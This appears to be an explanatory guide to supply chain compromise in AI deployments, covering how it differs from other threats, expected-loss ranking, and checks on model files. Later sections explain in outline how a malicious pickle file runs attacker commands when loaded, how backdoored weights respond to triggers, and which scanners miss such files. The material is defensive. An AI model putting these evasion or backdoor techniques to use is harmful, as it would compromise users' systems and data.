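# Supply chain compromise in AI deployments: how it differs from external attack, insider threat and regulatory non-compliance, and which controls fit each

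## Four threats and where each one starts

An AI deployment is a trained model running inside a larger computer system, along with the people who run it and the companies that supply its parts. It can come to harm in four ways. An attacker can break in from outside. Someone with legitimate access can misuse it. A component or service from outside the organisation, such as a software package or a model file, can introduce the harm, which security specialists call supply chain compromise. The organisation can also break a law or a contract, sometimes while every machine works as designed.

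These threats start in different places, so a defence against one may be useless against another. Strong login security does not stop an attacker whose code arrives inside a package that the company's own engineers install. An organisation that treats every incident as an external attack will tend to buy more login security after a loss that login security could not have prevented.

### What a deployment is made of

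An AI deployment consists of the model, the data it learned from or consults, the software around it, the machines it runs on, the people who operate it, and the suppliers behind all of these. The model is a set of weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories treat the AI as one software component connected to sensors, data storage and other programs. They add that an attacker who can get into the surrounding system will often find this easier than the mathematical attacks on models common in the academic literature.

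The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a scenario where an organisation sets up an AI agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions instead of only producing text. The agent sorts customer support tickets and calls internal tools to look up account details. The organisation also adds a scheduling component from another company. The deployment therefore includes a model, stored tickets and account data, ordinary software, staff, and at least one outside supplier whose code runs inside the system.

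These parts have trust boundaries between them, where a system stops accepting input or access without a check. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists some typical ones, such as those between the public internet and a private network, between two virtual machines, and between two containers. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may need to treat the data as untrusted until it has validated it. The support agent has boundaries where customers submit tickets, where staff log in to administer it, and where it reaches the account database. There should also be one around the scheduling component, but in the scenario the organisation grants that component broad access at start-up without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker who compromises the component can then use the agent to reach account-management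 functions, because the agent still relies on old authorisation decisions, and from there can move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Microsoft also tells designers to challenge their security assumptions. Its examples include two that people have stopped checking: that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code, and that all authenticated users mean well.

### The six parts of the AI supply chain

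Suppliers provide everything from datasets to graphics cards, so the category needs to be divided further. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) divides the AI supply chain into six parts: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It published this guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea.

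Training data can be poisoned with malicious examples that change how the finished model behaves. A model file can run hidden code when loaded, or contain a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. AI software depends on long chains of libraries, any of which may be vulnerable or a lookalike of a genuine library. In 2024, users who installed one compromised AI library also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. Infrastructure and hardware mostly share the risks of ordinary computing, though specialised AI chips add their own drivers and firmware. Third-party services add risks from the supplier's own suppliers, its security lapses, and whatever it shares with other customers.

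Other bodies divide the supply chain differently. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, divides it into data, model, application and infrastructure. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in the ATLAS public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, mentions hardware, data, AI software and the model. Smith and Ingram use five parts, including a separate one for the run-time environment. These differences are mostly in the labels, but only the eight-country list has a separate category for third-party services. This is an advantage because a company that rents its model over the internet has no weights file to inspect and has to manage the provider instead.

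### Three attackers and a failed duty

Attackers can be classified by the access they start with. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a rule system that uses evidence in a project's files to determine which attack techniques the existing controls would still permit. This doesn't require knowing an attacker's identity or motive, so the paper defines three access positions instead: an API-level attacker, an insider with authorised data access, and a supply chain adversary. (An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a system.) A deployment may be exposed to any subset of these. For example, a model on a laptop with no network connection has no API-level attacker, but a supply chain adversary could have tampered with its weights before they reached the laptop.

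An external adversary starts with no authorised access and reaches the deployment through what it exposes to the outside. The simplest case is an API-level attacker, who sends requests through the normal channel, sees only the responses, and cannot change source code or configuration without a further break-in. External adversaries also include attackers who don't need to interact with the model, such as a gang that exploits an unpatched server or a caller who uses a faked voice to trick an employee into revealing a password.

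An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, deliberately or through carelessness. Huang and colleagues describe an insider who is permitted to use a pipeline and can read, inject or alter the training and operational data within it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider guide in September 2026 and, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), warns that privileged staff could also alter a model's parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools. Carelessness belongs in the definition because much of the remedy is the same. For example, someone whose account cannot open patient records can't steal them or send them to the wrong address.

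Supply chain compromise is harm that enters through a component or service the deployment already trusts. The attacker starts with control of that component or service, or of its delivery route, and may never touch the victim's network directly. Huang and colleagues describe this adversary as able to influence upstream dependencies, the inputs to a software build, the distribution of model files, and provenance metadata (the records of where a file came from). Influence over provenance metadata is awkward for defenders because a careful customer would consult those records.

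The controls against these attackers differ too. For the supply chain adversary, the same paper lists fixed component versions, signatures, provenance attestation (a signed record of where, how and from what source a file was built) and vulnerability scanning. For the insider, it lists data governance, access control, audit logs and the separation of duties between people, none of which are on the first list. In the paper, strengthening one subset of controls across five open-source AI projects did not change the worst-case risk, because that risk depended on controls outside the subset.

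Regulatory non-compliance is failure to meet a legal or contractual duty, and it can cause loss without an attacker. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) helps explain why it fits awkwardly with the other three threats. The taxonomy sorts AI threats into nine domains, such as poisoning, bias and supply chain, and separately classifies the resulting losses as confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal or reputation. "Legal" is therefore a kind of loss, which can follow an attack or occur without one. When somebody reconstructs private training data by querying a model, the event is technically a privacy breach, but the organisation also faces fines and a damaged reputation. Legal loss can also arise when a model treats applicants unfairly because of flawed data, with no adversary involved. Huwyler criticises attack catalogues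 such as ATLAS for concentrating on malicious intent and leaving out most failures of this second kind.

Legal duties can apply to trust boundaries. Microsoft gives the example of a sovereign cloud, which must keep stored data inside its own boundary, and notes that US health-privacy rules sometimes bar patient data from crossing one. Suppose a hospital under such a rule approves a plan to send patient notes to a model hosted abroad. The hospital would be in breach from the first note it sent, even if the connection were encrypted, the provider honest and every login genuine, and the transfer would not trigger a security alert.

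### Why one incident can fit several labels

The four labels describe different aspects of an incident. "External adversary" and "insider" describe who acted, "supply chain compromise" describes the path the attack took, and "non-compliance" describes a duty that somebody failed to meet. The labels can therefore overlap, and many incidents fit several at once.

The 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library that developers use to call language models from different providers, is a clear example. PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages, describes it in its *Incident Report* (2026). A compromise of the security scanner Trivy exposed a publishing token, and releases of LiteLLM that stole credentials on installation then appeared on PyPI. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The attackers were external, because they had no authorised access at the organisations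 they stole from, but they got in through the supply chain. A victim whose stolen credentials gave access to a database of personal records might well also have had a legal duty to report the breach.

The major classification schemes also make this distinction between actor and path. VERIS, Verizon's vocabulary for recording breaches, divides actors into external, internal and partner. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* counts a partner as the actor only if the partner initiates the incident, not if an attacker merely uses it as a vector. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attack techniques, likewise includes supply chain compromise. The entry, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*, defines it as manipulating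 a product or its delivery before the final consumer receives it. This includes "second-order" cases, in which attackers use access gained from one compromised product to compromise another. The path from Trivy to LiteLLM fits that description.

The schemes classify people differently. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access, which includes a former employee or a vendor's repair technician with a badge. Verizon classes former employees as external actors and vendors as partners. Neither is wrong, but an organisation's figures under one scheme are not directly comparable with figures from the other.

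AI agents make these threats even harder to tell apart. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's own identity. To someone reading those logs, the attack resembles the work of a dishonest employee. The Directorate describes a compromised agent as something an attacker can exploit "as an insider threat".

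### Classify by the path a control could have closed

Most of these incidents can be classified by the path that a control could have closed. If there was no hostile path to close and the loss came from an unmet duty, the incident is non-compliance. Classifying by path is practical because engineers can usually reconstruct the path and then block it, whereas the attacker's identity may stay unknown for months or permanently.

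By this rule, the poisoned LiteLLM release is a supply chain compromise for everyone who installed it, no matter who made it. The procurement agent case is too, because the attacker got in through a tool the agent trusted. A former employee who logs in with an account that nobody closed is an insider, since removing the access would have stopped them. A vendor's technician who abuses a login is also an insider, but a tampered update from the same vendor is a supply chain compromise. A stranger with a stolen password is an external attacker if stronger authentication would have kept them out. An employee who pastes client files into an unapproved chatbot is a careless insider. If management had approved the same transfer in breach of a contract, it would be non-compliance, because no limit on the employee's access would have failed.

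The same incident can be a different type of threat for different organizations. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that misconfigured storage permissions or weak signing could let a malicious insider alter a model's weights and compromise many downstream applications. This is an insider incident for the model's developer, who could have prevented it with tighter permissions, but a supply chain compromise for the downstream companies, which don't control those permissions and can act only on what they receive.

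MITRE notes that an attacker who has compromised a component sometimes also needs secondary access to complete the attack. For example, a backdoored model may do no harm until someone sends it the trigger, perhaps through the public API. A request containing the trigger can look like any other, so it is normally better to stop the attack by checking and containing the model. Where either of two controls would have been enough, it makes sense to record both. The totals will then exceed the number of incidents, which complicates statistics but does no harm when deciding what to fix.

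The table lists the four threats and the primary control for each, which is the measure that most directly blocks that threat's path. Exposure reduction means leaving fewer things reachable from outside. Least privilege means giving each account only the access its task requires, and two-person approval means requiring two people to approve a sensitive action. Containment limits what a trusted component can reach if it turns out to be hostile.

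| Threat | Starting position | What the victim sees | Primary control | What that control cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External adversary | No authorised access | Odd requests, failed logins, attempts to exploit exposed services | Exposure reduction and authentication, with prompt patching | Code that staff install themselves; misuse of a valid account; flaws nobody has reported yet |
| Insider | Authorised access | A valid account doing what its role allows | Least privilege with two-person approval | Misuse within the permissions granted; two approvers who collude |
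| Supply chain compromise | Control of something the deployment trusts | A normal installation, download or update | Verification plus containment of trusted components | Harm already present when the supplier signed the file; misuse within the access that containment permits |
| Regulatory non-compliance | No attacker needed | Often nothing until an audit, a complaint or a regulator's letter | Documented duties with evidence | An attack on a system whose paperwork is in order |

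The supply chain row is the only one that pairs a check with a control for when the check fails. Checksums, hashes and digital signatures confirm that a file matches what its source published. As the Australian Signals Directorate points out, they don't detect changes made before publication, so a poisoned dataset or model with a valid signature will pass. Containment limits the damage a malicious component can do after passing every check. In the support-ticket scenario, checking permissions afresh on each request and isolating the agents from each other would have kept the compromised scheduler from reaching the refunds.

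## How to tell which threat dominates a deployment

The dominant threat to a deployment is whichever of the four has the largest expected annual loss. This is the average number of incidents per year multiplied by the average cost of an incident. For example, a threat that causes a $3 million loss about once every five years has an expected loss of $0.6 million a year.

To find the dominant threat, an organisation lists who and what can reach the deployment, estimates how many incidents a year will come through each path and the average cost of each one, multiplies the two, and ranks the results. Most of the estimates will be rough, so it then tests how far an estimate would have to move to change the ranking. This shows whether the ranking is reliable enough to guide spending.

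### Listing the paths and estimating the losses

Trust boundaries are a good starting point for the list because most paths cross one. For example, a software firm's engineers might use coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and install the packages it needs. An external adversary could reach the firm through its login pages or fraudulent emails to staff. The insiders are the engineers, the contractors and anyone else who still has a working account. The supply chain includes the packages that the agents install, the plug-ins in the engineers' editors and the company that hosts the model. The firm may also have promised customers that their code will stay in a certain country, and it could break that promise without any attacker.

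The list should cover software accounts as well as people, since agents and automated jobs also hold passwords and keys but would not appear in a staff directory. Only 46% of breached organisations secured these "non-human identities" in their AI workflows, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

Each path then needs a frequency and a cost. A frequency of 0.20 means one incident every five years on average. The cost should include investigation, downtime, lost customers, lawsuits and fines. Insurers use the same two quantities. The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) from Chubb, a large insurer, defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim.

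Each loss should appear on one path only, or the total will count it twice. If a poisoned package leaks personal data and a regulator fines the firm, the fine counts toward the supply chain path, not as a separate non-compliance loss.

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid that scores likelihood and impact as low, medium or high. Huwyler argues that such grids give arbitrary and inconsistent results, and prefers numerical estimates of frequency and loss. A grid can easily put a $0.6 million threat and a $0.4 million threat in the same square, so it doesn't show which is larger.

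### Adding the effect of controls

The formula for the total expected loss is:

L = Σ_i f_i · c_i · Π_j (1 − e_ij)

Here f_i is the yearly frequency of incidents on path i, and c_i is their average cost. The effectiveness of control j on path i is e_ij, which ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1 (removes the entire loss). Π multiplies together the fractions of the loss that remain after each control, and Σ adds up the paths. If f and c already reflect existing controls, the product should include only new ones.

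Suppose the software firm's supply chain path has a frequency of 0.20 and a cost of $3 million, giving an expected loss of $0.60 million. A control that halves this loss leaves $0.30 million, and a second control that removes 40% of the remainder leaves $0.18 million.

If every control has zero effectiveness on path i, the product for that path is 1 and its loss stays at f_i·c_i. No other path can have a negative loss, so the total can't fall below f_i·c_i, however good the controls are elsewhere. Suppose the firm's total expected loss is $1.20 million, with $0.60 million from the supply chain, $0.40 million from external adversaries and $0.20 million from the other two threats. Login security that stops 90% of the external loss would cut the total to $0.84 million, and perfect login security would cut it to $0.80 million, but neither would reduce the $0.60 million supply chain loss.

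Two simplifications in the formula can make a set of controls look more effective than it is. First, it assumes that controls fail independently. Two package scanners that each catch half of all malicious packages would then together miss a quarter, but if both rely on the same list of known threats, they will miss nearly half. Second, it assumes that a control only removes risk. Security tools are also components of the deployment, and the LiteLLM compromise began with a security scanner. A new tool with broad access may need its own entry on the supply chain path.

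Huwyler's method also allows for controls that reduce the cost of an incident instead of its frequency. For example, isolating the machines where agents install packages would limit what a malicious package could steal, even though one would be just as likely to arrive. In the formula, halving the cost has the same effect as halving the frequency.

### Four worked examples

The table applies the method to four deployments, using invented figures. Each cell shows yearly frequency × cost = expected loss, with dollar amounts in millions.

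| Deployment (invented figures) | External adversary | Insider | Supply chain compromise | Regulatory non-compliance | Dominant threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm with coding agents | 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 | 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 | 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 | Supply chain compromise |
| Public chatbot | 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | External adversary |
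| Hospital running an open-weight model | 0.08 × 5 = 0.40 | 0.06 × 5 = 0.30 | 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | Regulatory non-compliance |
| Offline defence system | 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 | 0.02 × 50 = 1.00 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.50 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | Insider |

The software firm's agents constantly install outside code, so supply chain compromise is its most frequent threat. Halving that risk would save $0.30 million a year, while halving the risk of external attack would save $0.20 million. The firm would therefore do better to start with the supply chain control, unless it costs over $0.10 million a year more than the external one. In that case the external control is the better first purchase, even though supply chain compromise is the dominant threat and accounts for the largest loss.

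This ranking is fairly fragile. The supply chain path ranks first only while its frequency multiplied by $3 million exceeds $0.40 million, which takes more than about 0.13 incidents a year. If the frequency fell from one incident in five years to less than one in seven and a half, the path would drop to second place. Few firms could tell those two rates apart from their own records.

Anyone on the internet can send requests to the public chatbot, and its loss from external attack is three times the next largest loss. The frequency of external attacks would have to fall from 0.30 to below 0.10 before supply chain compromise caused the largest loss, so the operator can be fairly confident in this ranking even with poor data.

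The hospital runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, on its own machines. Non-compliance incidents cost less each than incidents from any other threat, but they are frequent enough to give non-compliance the highest expected loss. Ranking the threats by cost per incident alone would put the supply chain first, although it is joint last by expected loss. Non-compliance accounts for only $0.60 million of the $1.60 million total, so most of the hospital's expected loss would remain if it dealt with non-compliance alone.

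The defence system has no network connection, so an external attack is very unlikely, and the people allowed into the room are the largest risk. Insider incidents would have to be half as frequent, one in 100 years instead of one in 50, for their expected loss to match that of the supply chain. No organisation can check such a rate against its own history. A 2% chance of losing $50 million also has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million, so an organisation that could not survive the larger loss should look at the worst single loss on each path as well as the average.

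Dividing the largest loss by the second largest gives a quick measure of how strong each ranking is. The ratio is 1.5 for the software firm and the hospital, 2 for the defence system and 3 for the chatbot. If the errors in the top two losses are independent and lognormal, with 90% of them within a factor of three in either direction, the software firm's true loss from the supply chain would exceed its true loss from the external threat in about two cases out of three. For the chatbot, the true loss from the external threat would exceed that from the supply chain in nearly nine cases out of ten.

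When two threats are this close, a control that reduces both may be the best choice. Cutting the software firm's external and supply chain losses by a third would save about $0.33 million, slightly more than would be saved by halving the supply chain loss alone. Restricting what the build machines can reach might do this, since it hinders both intruders and malicious packages.

### Base rates for frequency

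Estimates usually start from published base rates. The largest collection is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the cases, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. External actors appeared in 88% of breaches and internal actors in 12%. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for just under 4% of breaches and employees' errors for nearly 9%, so errors were the larger part of the insider problem in these data.

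The third-party share in the same data rose from 30% the year before to 48%, but it varies by industry. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts it at 61% in manufacturing and 32% in healthcare. The internal share is 5% in manufacturing, 19% in healthcare and 44% in public administration. A hospital that started from the overall averages would underestimate its insider risk and overestimate its third-party risk.

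The 88% and the 48% add up to more than 100% because the first is the share of breaches that involved an external actor and the second is the share whose path ran through a third party. At least 36% of breaches must have involved both, so the two figures don't show that external attack is nearly twice as common as supply chain compromise.

Verizon's "third-party involvement" category also covers much more than supply chain compromise. It includes three situations: a flaw or backdoor in a supplier's software, a break-in at a supplier that holds the organisation's data, and an attacker moving from a supplier's network into the customer's. The first includes most cases where an attacker exploited a bug in a commercial product, and exploited bugs were the entry point for 31% of breaches, excluding errors and misuse. Many of those count as external attacks, because patching promptly would have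 blocked them. Many thefts of customer passwords, which fall under the second situation, are also external attacks. The 48% is therefore closer to an upper limit on supply chain compromise than to an estimate of it.

Narrower definitions give far smaller shares. Huwyler classified 133 incidents that a public database of AI failures recorded between May and November 2025, and placed seven, or 5%, under supply chain. Misuse, which includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as attacks on deployed systems, made up 61%. Most of those incidents would not appear in a breach study, so the 5% and the 48% do not contradict each other. A software firm could not use either figure as its own estimate.

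IBM's annual study, which the Ponemon Institute carries out with IBM's sponsorship, has more data on AI systems. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) found that over 20% of them reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, compared with 13% a year earlier. Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins were a cause in 27% of cases, and cloud misconfigurations in another 27%. Those percentages probably refer to the organisations with AI breaches, in which case each represents only about 34 organisations. The category of APIs, applications and plug-ins also mixes supply chain compromise with external attack, since it covers both malicious plug-ins and unprotected APIs.

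IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also reports similar incident rates for open-source and vendor-supplied AI. An organisation should therefore not lower its estimate of how often supply chain compromise occurs simply because it pays for its model. The study found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI.

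### Base rates for cost

Average costs differ little between paths. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives an average of $4.92 million for breaches by malicious insiders and $4.91 million for those through third-party vendors and the supply chain. When costs are this similar, the ranking depends on frequency, so an organisation with limited time should spend most of it estimating frequency.

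The global average in IBM's 2026 study was $4.99 million, but the typical loss may be far smaller. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examines about 70,000 American cyber insurance claims, of which 38,181 had recorded losses. The median loss was $83,000. One claim in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in forty exceeded $5 million. Verizon deliberately discloses only that the average has seven figures, which would make it at least twelve times the median.

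Verizon prefers the median because a few enormous losses cannot distort it, which is sensible for describing a typical breach. The formula needs the average, because those enormous losses are part of what an organisation can expect to pay over many years. Using the median would understate the expected loss from every path, most of all from the paths with the most extreme losses.

Supply chain compromise seems to be one of those paths. Software supply chain incidents made up only 2% of the insurance claims, and their median loss was $252,666, but the largest 2.5% of losses each exceeded $100 million. Those losses put the average at $2.5 million or more, about ten times the median. There are at most a few dozen such claims, so the average could change considerably with a few more years of data. The category also includes faulty updates that caused outages with no attacker involved. Half of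 the known losses across supply chain and third-party incidents combined came from business interruption, which an estimate based only on stolen data would miss.

Insurance data also record only what a policy covers, so Verizon treats its figures as minimums. The median cost rose with company size, from about $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million to about $283,000 for those above $250 million. The costs in the worked examples would be far too high for most small businesses.

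Non-compliance has the weakest evidence of the four threats. Legal liability appeared in 6.4% of claims, and fewer than 50 claims included penalties or fines. The true share is probably higher, because lawsuits can take years and a fine that did not follow a breach may never be reported to a cyber insurer. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, lists non-compliance and supply chain compromise among the biggest contributors to higher breach costs. To assess non-compliance as a threat in its own right, an organisation will usually have to rely on regulators' past decisions, its contracts and its own audits.

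### Turning a share into a frequency

If insiders caused 12% of known breaches, it doesn't follow that any particular organisation has a 12% chance of an insider breach, because the data leave out failed attacks, undetected breaches and organisations that had no breach that year. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that confusing a share of breaches with the probability of being breached is common and leads to bad decisions.

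To calculate a threat's frequency, the organisation first needs an estimate of how often it will suffer a breach of any kind, perhaps from an insurer or its own history. If it expected 0.15 breaches a year (an invented figure) and insiders caused 12% of them, the insider frequency would be 0.018 a year, or about one incident in 55 years.

The organisation should then adjust that figure for its own circumstances. Martin-Vegue considers the organisation's incident history the strongest evidence, followed by what hired testers find when they attack its defences, whether it lacks the controls that failed in other breaches, and how well it detects problems. Comparisons with peers and insurers' questionnaires carry less weight. In the appendix's example, attackers have successfully phished a hospital's staff twice in eighteen months and 28% of employees click on simulated phishing emails, so the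 hospital should assume a higher phishing risk than its industry's baseline.

Insider estimates need a further correction because insiders are hard to catch, and this correction can change a ranking. Verizon attributes part of a recent fall in recorded misuse to changes in which organisations supply data and how well they can detect misuse. In the hospital example, the insider frequency is 0.06 and the cost is $5 million. If that frequency came from known incidents and the hospital notices only half of all incidents, the true frequency is 0.12 and the expected cost is $0.60 million, level with non-compliance. At the software firm, the insider threat would match the supply chain threat only if the firm missed five out of six insider incidents.

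Some of the rise in Verizon's third-party share of breaches, from 30% to 48%, may reflect a change in how it collects data. This year Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of victims in such a campaign, and each may count as a third-party breach. The rise therefore doesn't justify a 60% increase in a firm's own estimate of how often supply chain compromise occurs.

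Breach studies also leave out some AI failures. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised obtained data. A poisoned model that gave wrong answers for months without leaking anything would not qualify, however much damage it did. Organisations that depend on a model's decisions should account for those losses separately.

### Signs that a ranking is wrong

The clearest sign is an incident on a path that the ranking placed near the bottom. The software firm estimated its insider frequency at 0.02, or about a 2% chance of an incident in any one year. If one occurs in the first year, the firm may have been unlucky, but the estimate was more likely too low. Near misses count too, because a malicious package that a scanner blocks is still evidence of how often such packages arrive.

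A year without an incident is weaker evidence, because there is an 82% chance of one even at a frequency of 0.20. Several such years can still change the ranking. Suppose the firm's estimate of 0.20 carries as much weight as a record of one incident in five years. After three more years with no incident, the estimate would fall to one in eight, or 0.125. That is below the 0.13 at which the ranking flips, provided the external estimate is based on more data and has not changed.

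A lack of recorded incidents should move a path down the ranking only if the firm would have noticed an incident. The firm can test its monitoring by placing a harmless imitation of a malicious package where an agent will install it and seeing whether anyone raises an alarm. If nobody does, the lack of recorded incidents is not evidence that the path is safe.

A ranking may also be wrong because the list was incomplete. If an incident comes through a browser extension or a forgotten service account that nobody had listed, the frequencies for the listed paths may be accurate but the total will still be too low. Unapproved AI tools are a likely gap. Baker Donelson reports that incidents involving them rose from 20% to 43% in a year in IBM's study, and that more than one in five of the organisations affected paid a regulatory fine. Most of these cases would fall under careless insiders, but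 many organisations think of insider threat only as theft.

A ranking can go out of date when the deployment changes. If the public chatbot gains the ability to issue refunds, the cost of an external attack rises as soon as the feature goes live. If it also starts loading plug-ins from outside developers, its supply chain frequency could pass 0.30, the point at which the supply chain threat would match the external threat in the original estimates. New tools, data and suppliers are each a reason to repeat the calculation without waiting for the annual review.

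## Checking model weights and training data before use

A downloaded model can do harm in two ways, and a check for one will usually miss the other. The file may contain malicious code that runs as soon as software loads it, or it may load harmlessly but have a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats the first danger as ordinary malware, which traditional security tools can look for. A backdoor has no malicious code to find, because the behaviour is stored in the same numerical weights as everything else the model has learned.

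Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes the general argument that a control at one layer of an AI system cannot detect an attack confined to another. This applies well to model files. A malware scanner reads the loading instructions but never runs the model, so it cannot observe how the model behaves. A behavioural test starts only after the model has loaded, when any malicious code in the loading instructions has already run.

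### File formats that can run code

Saving a trained model converts it into a sequence of bytes, and loading it reverses the conversion. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the formats for this into data-based and code-based ones. A data-based file holds the weights in a fixed layout, while a code-based file holds instructions that the loader runs to rebuild the model.

Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, is a widely used code-based format. Its instructions can import functions installed on the machine, call them, and change existing objects. Harmless files use these abilities to rebuild complicated models. A malicious file needs only two instructions, one to import the operating system's function for running commands and one to call it with the attacker's command. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the model, so it can copy their files and passwords.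 The model may then work normally, and the user may notice nothing.

Safetensors and GGUF restrict model files to data, so the loader has no instructions to carry out. They don't make a whole model repository safe, because weights usually come with other files. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists several packaging risks besides altered weights, including unsafe model code, malicious adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) and manipulated tokenizers (components that split text into the pieces a model reads). A repository with safetensors weights may still require the user to run an included Python script. Safetensors also doesn't prevent the weights themselves from containing a backdoor.

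The pickle format remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so an organisation that downloads only from large publishers can still encounter pickle.

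According to *PickleBall* (2025), publishers who convert a model to the safer safetensors format often keep the pickle version for older software, and repositories with both had 1.70 billion downloads a month. A script that downloads a whole repository will fetch both copies, so an organisation should approve an exact file rather than a repository.

Some loaders accept pickle files but refuse to run most of the instructions in them. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, has a weights-only mode that permits only a short list of functions. The PickleBall project built a similar loader, and Qin and colleagues report that it failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless models in its evaluation. The failures included 36 of the 51 YOLO models tested, which detect objects in images. A restricted loader is a good default, but an engineer who needs a model it can't load has a reason to turn it off.

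### What file scanners catch and miss

A scanner examines a file's instructions before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues compared three existing scanners with their own on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based files.

| Scanner | Files it could process | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
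| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| Qin and colleagues' scanner | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The error rates count only the files each scanner could process, which makes some scanners look better than they are. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged every malicious file it could read. But the test included seven malicious files packaged so that none of the three older scanners could process them, though ordinary machine learning software could still load them. ModelScan marked seven malicious files as safe and failed to process about nine more. An intake system should reject any file its scanner cannot read, because a system that treated unread files as safe would have let the malicious ones through.

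The false alarms come mostly from flagging functions by name. Many harmless models use a Python function that looks up part of an object, and attackers can use the same function. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in the study "unsafe", but the researchers inspected them by hand and found all 21 harmless. Suppose a company scans 1,000 pickle files a year and one is malicious (an invented rate). PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files as well, and staff who have dismissed that many false alarms may well dismiss the real one. Qin and colleagues' scanner would flag about seven harmless files.

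The newer scanner does better because it simulates the file's instructions without running the dangerous ones and has a language model judge how the file uses each suspicious function. Its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. The scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The team built the test collection itself, so the scanner may well do somewhat worse on other files.

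Scanners for pickle also give little protection against attacks in other formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's built-in scanners on a set of new attack files. PickleScan detected none of them and classified every one as "not a pickle", including one that did contain a malicious pickle. Another scanner caught some but also flagged harmless models made with Keras, a machine learning library, because they contained layers that can hold custom code. Hugging Face displays the most severe label from any of its scanners, so one scanner can catch what another misses.

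Some malicious files will pass the checks, so the first load should happen in an isolated process with no access to anything worth stealing. A disposable virtual machine is suitable if it has no network connection, no passwords or keys, and write access to only one output folder. If the model came as a pickle file, the same machine can load it once and save the weights as safetensors. This conversion has to happen in isolation because loading the pickle is the dangerous step. The organisation then keeps the new file, deletes the original and destroys the machine.

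### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different digest. If the publisher announces the digest, a customer can hash the downloaded copy and compare the two. This catches a damaged download or a copy that someone altered on another site. It doesn't catch an attacker who controls the publisher's download page, who can replace both the file and the digest.

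A digital signature deals with that case, as long as the attacker doesn't have the publisher's signing key:

1. The publisher creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which customers obtain by a route separate from the download page.
2. For each release, the publisher hashes every file, including the weights, tokenizer, settings and any code, and lists the digests in a manifest.
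3. The publisher signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The customer checks the signature with the public key, which shows that the manifest is genuine.
5. The customer hashes each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest, rejecting the release if any file is different, missing or extra.

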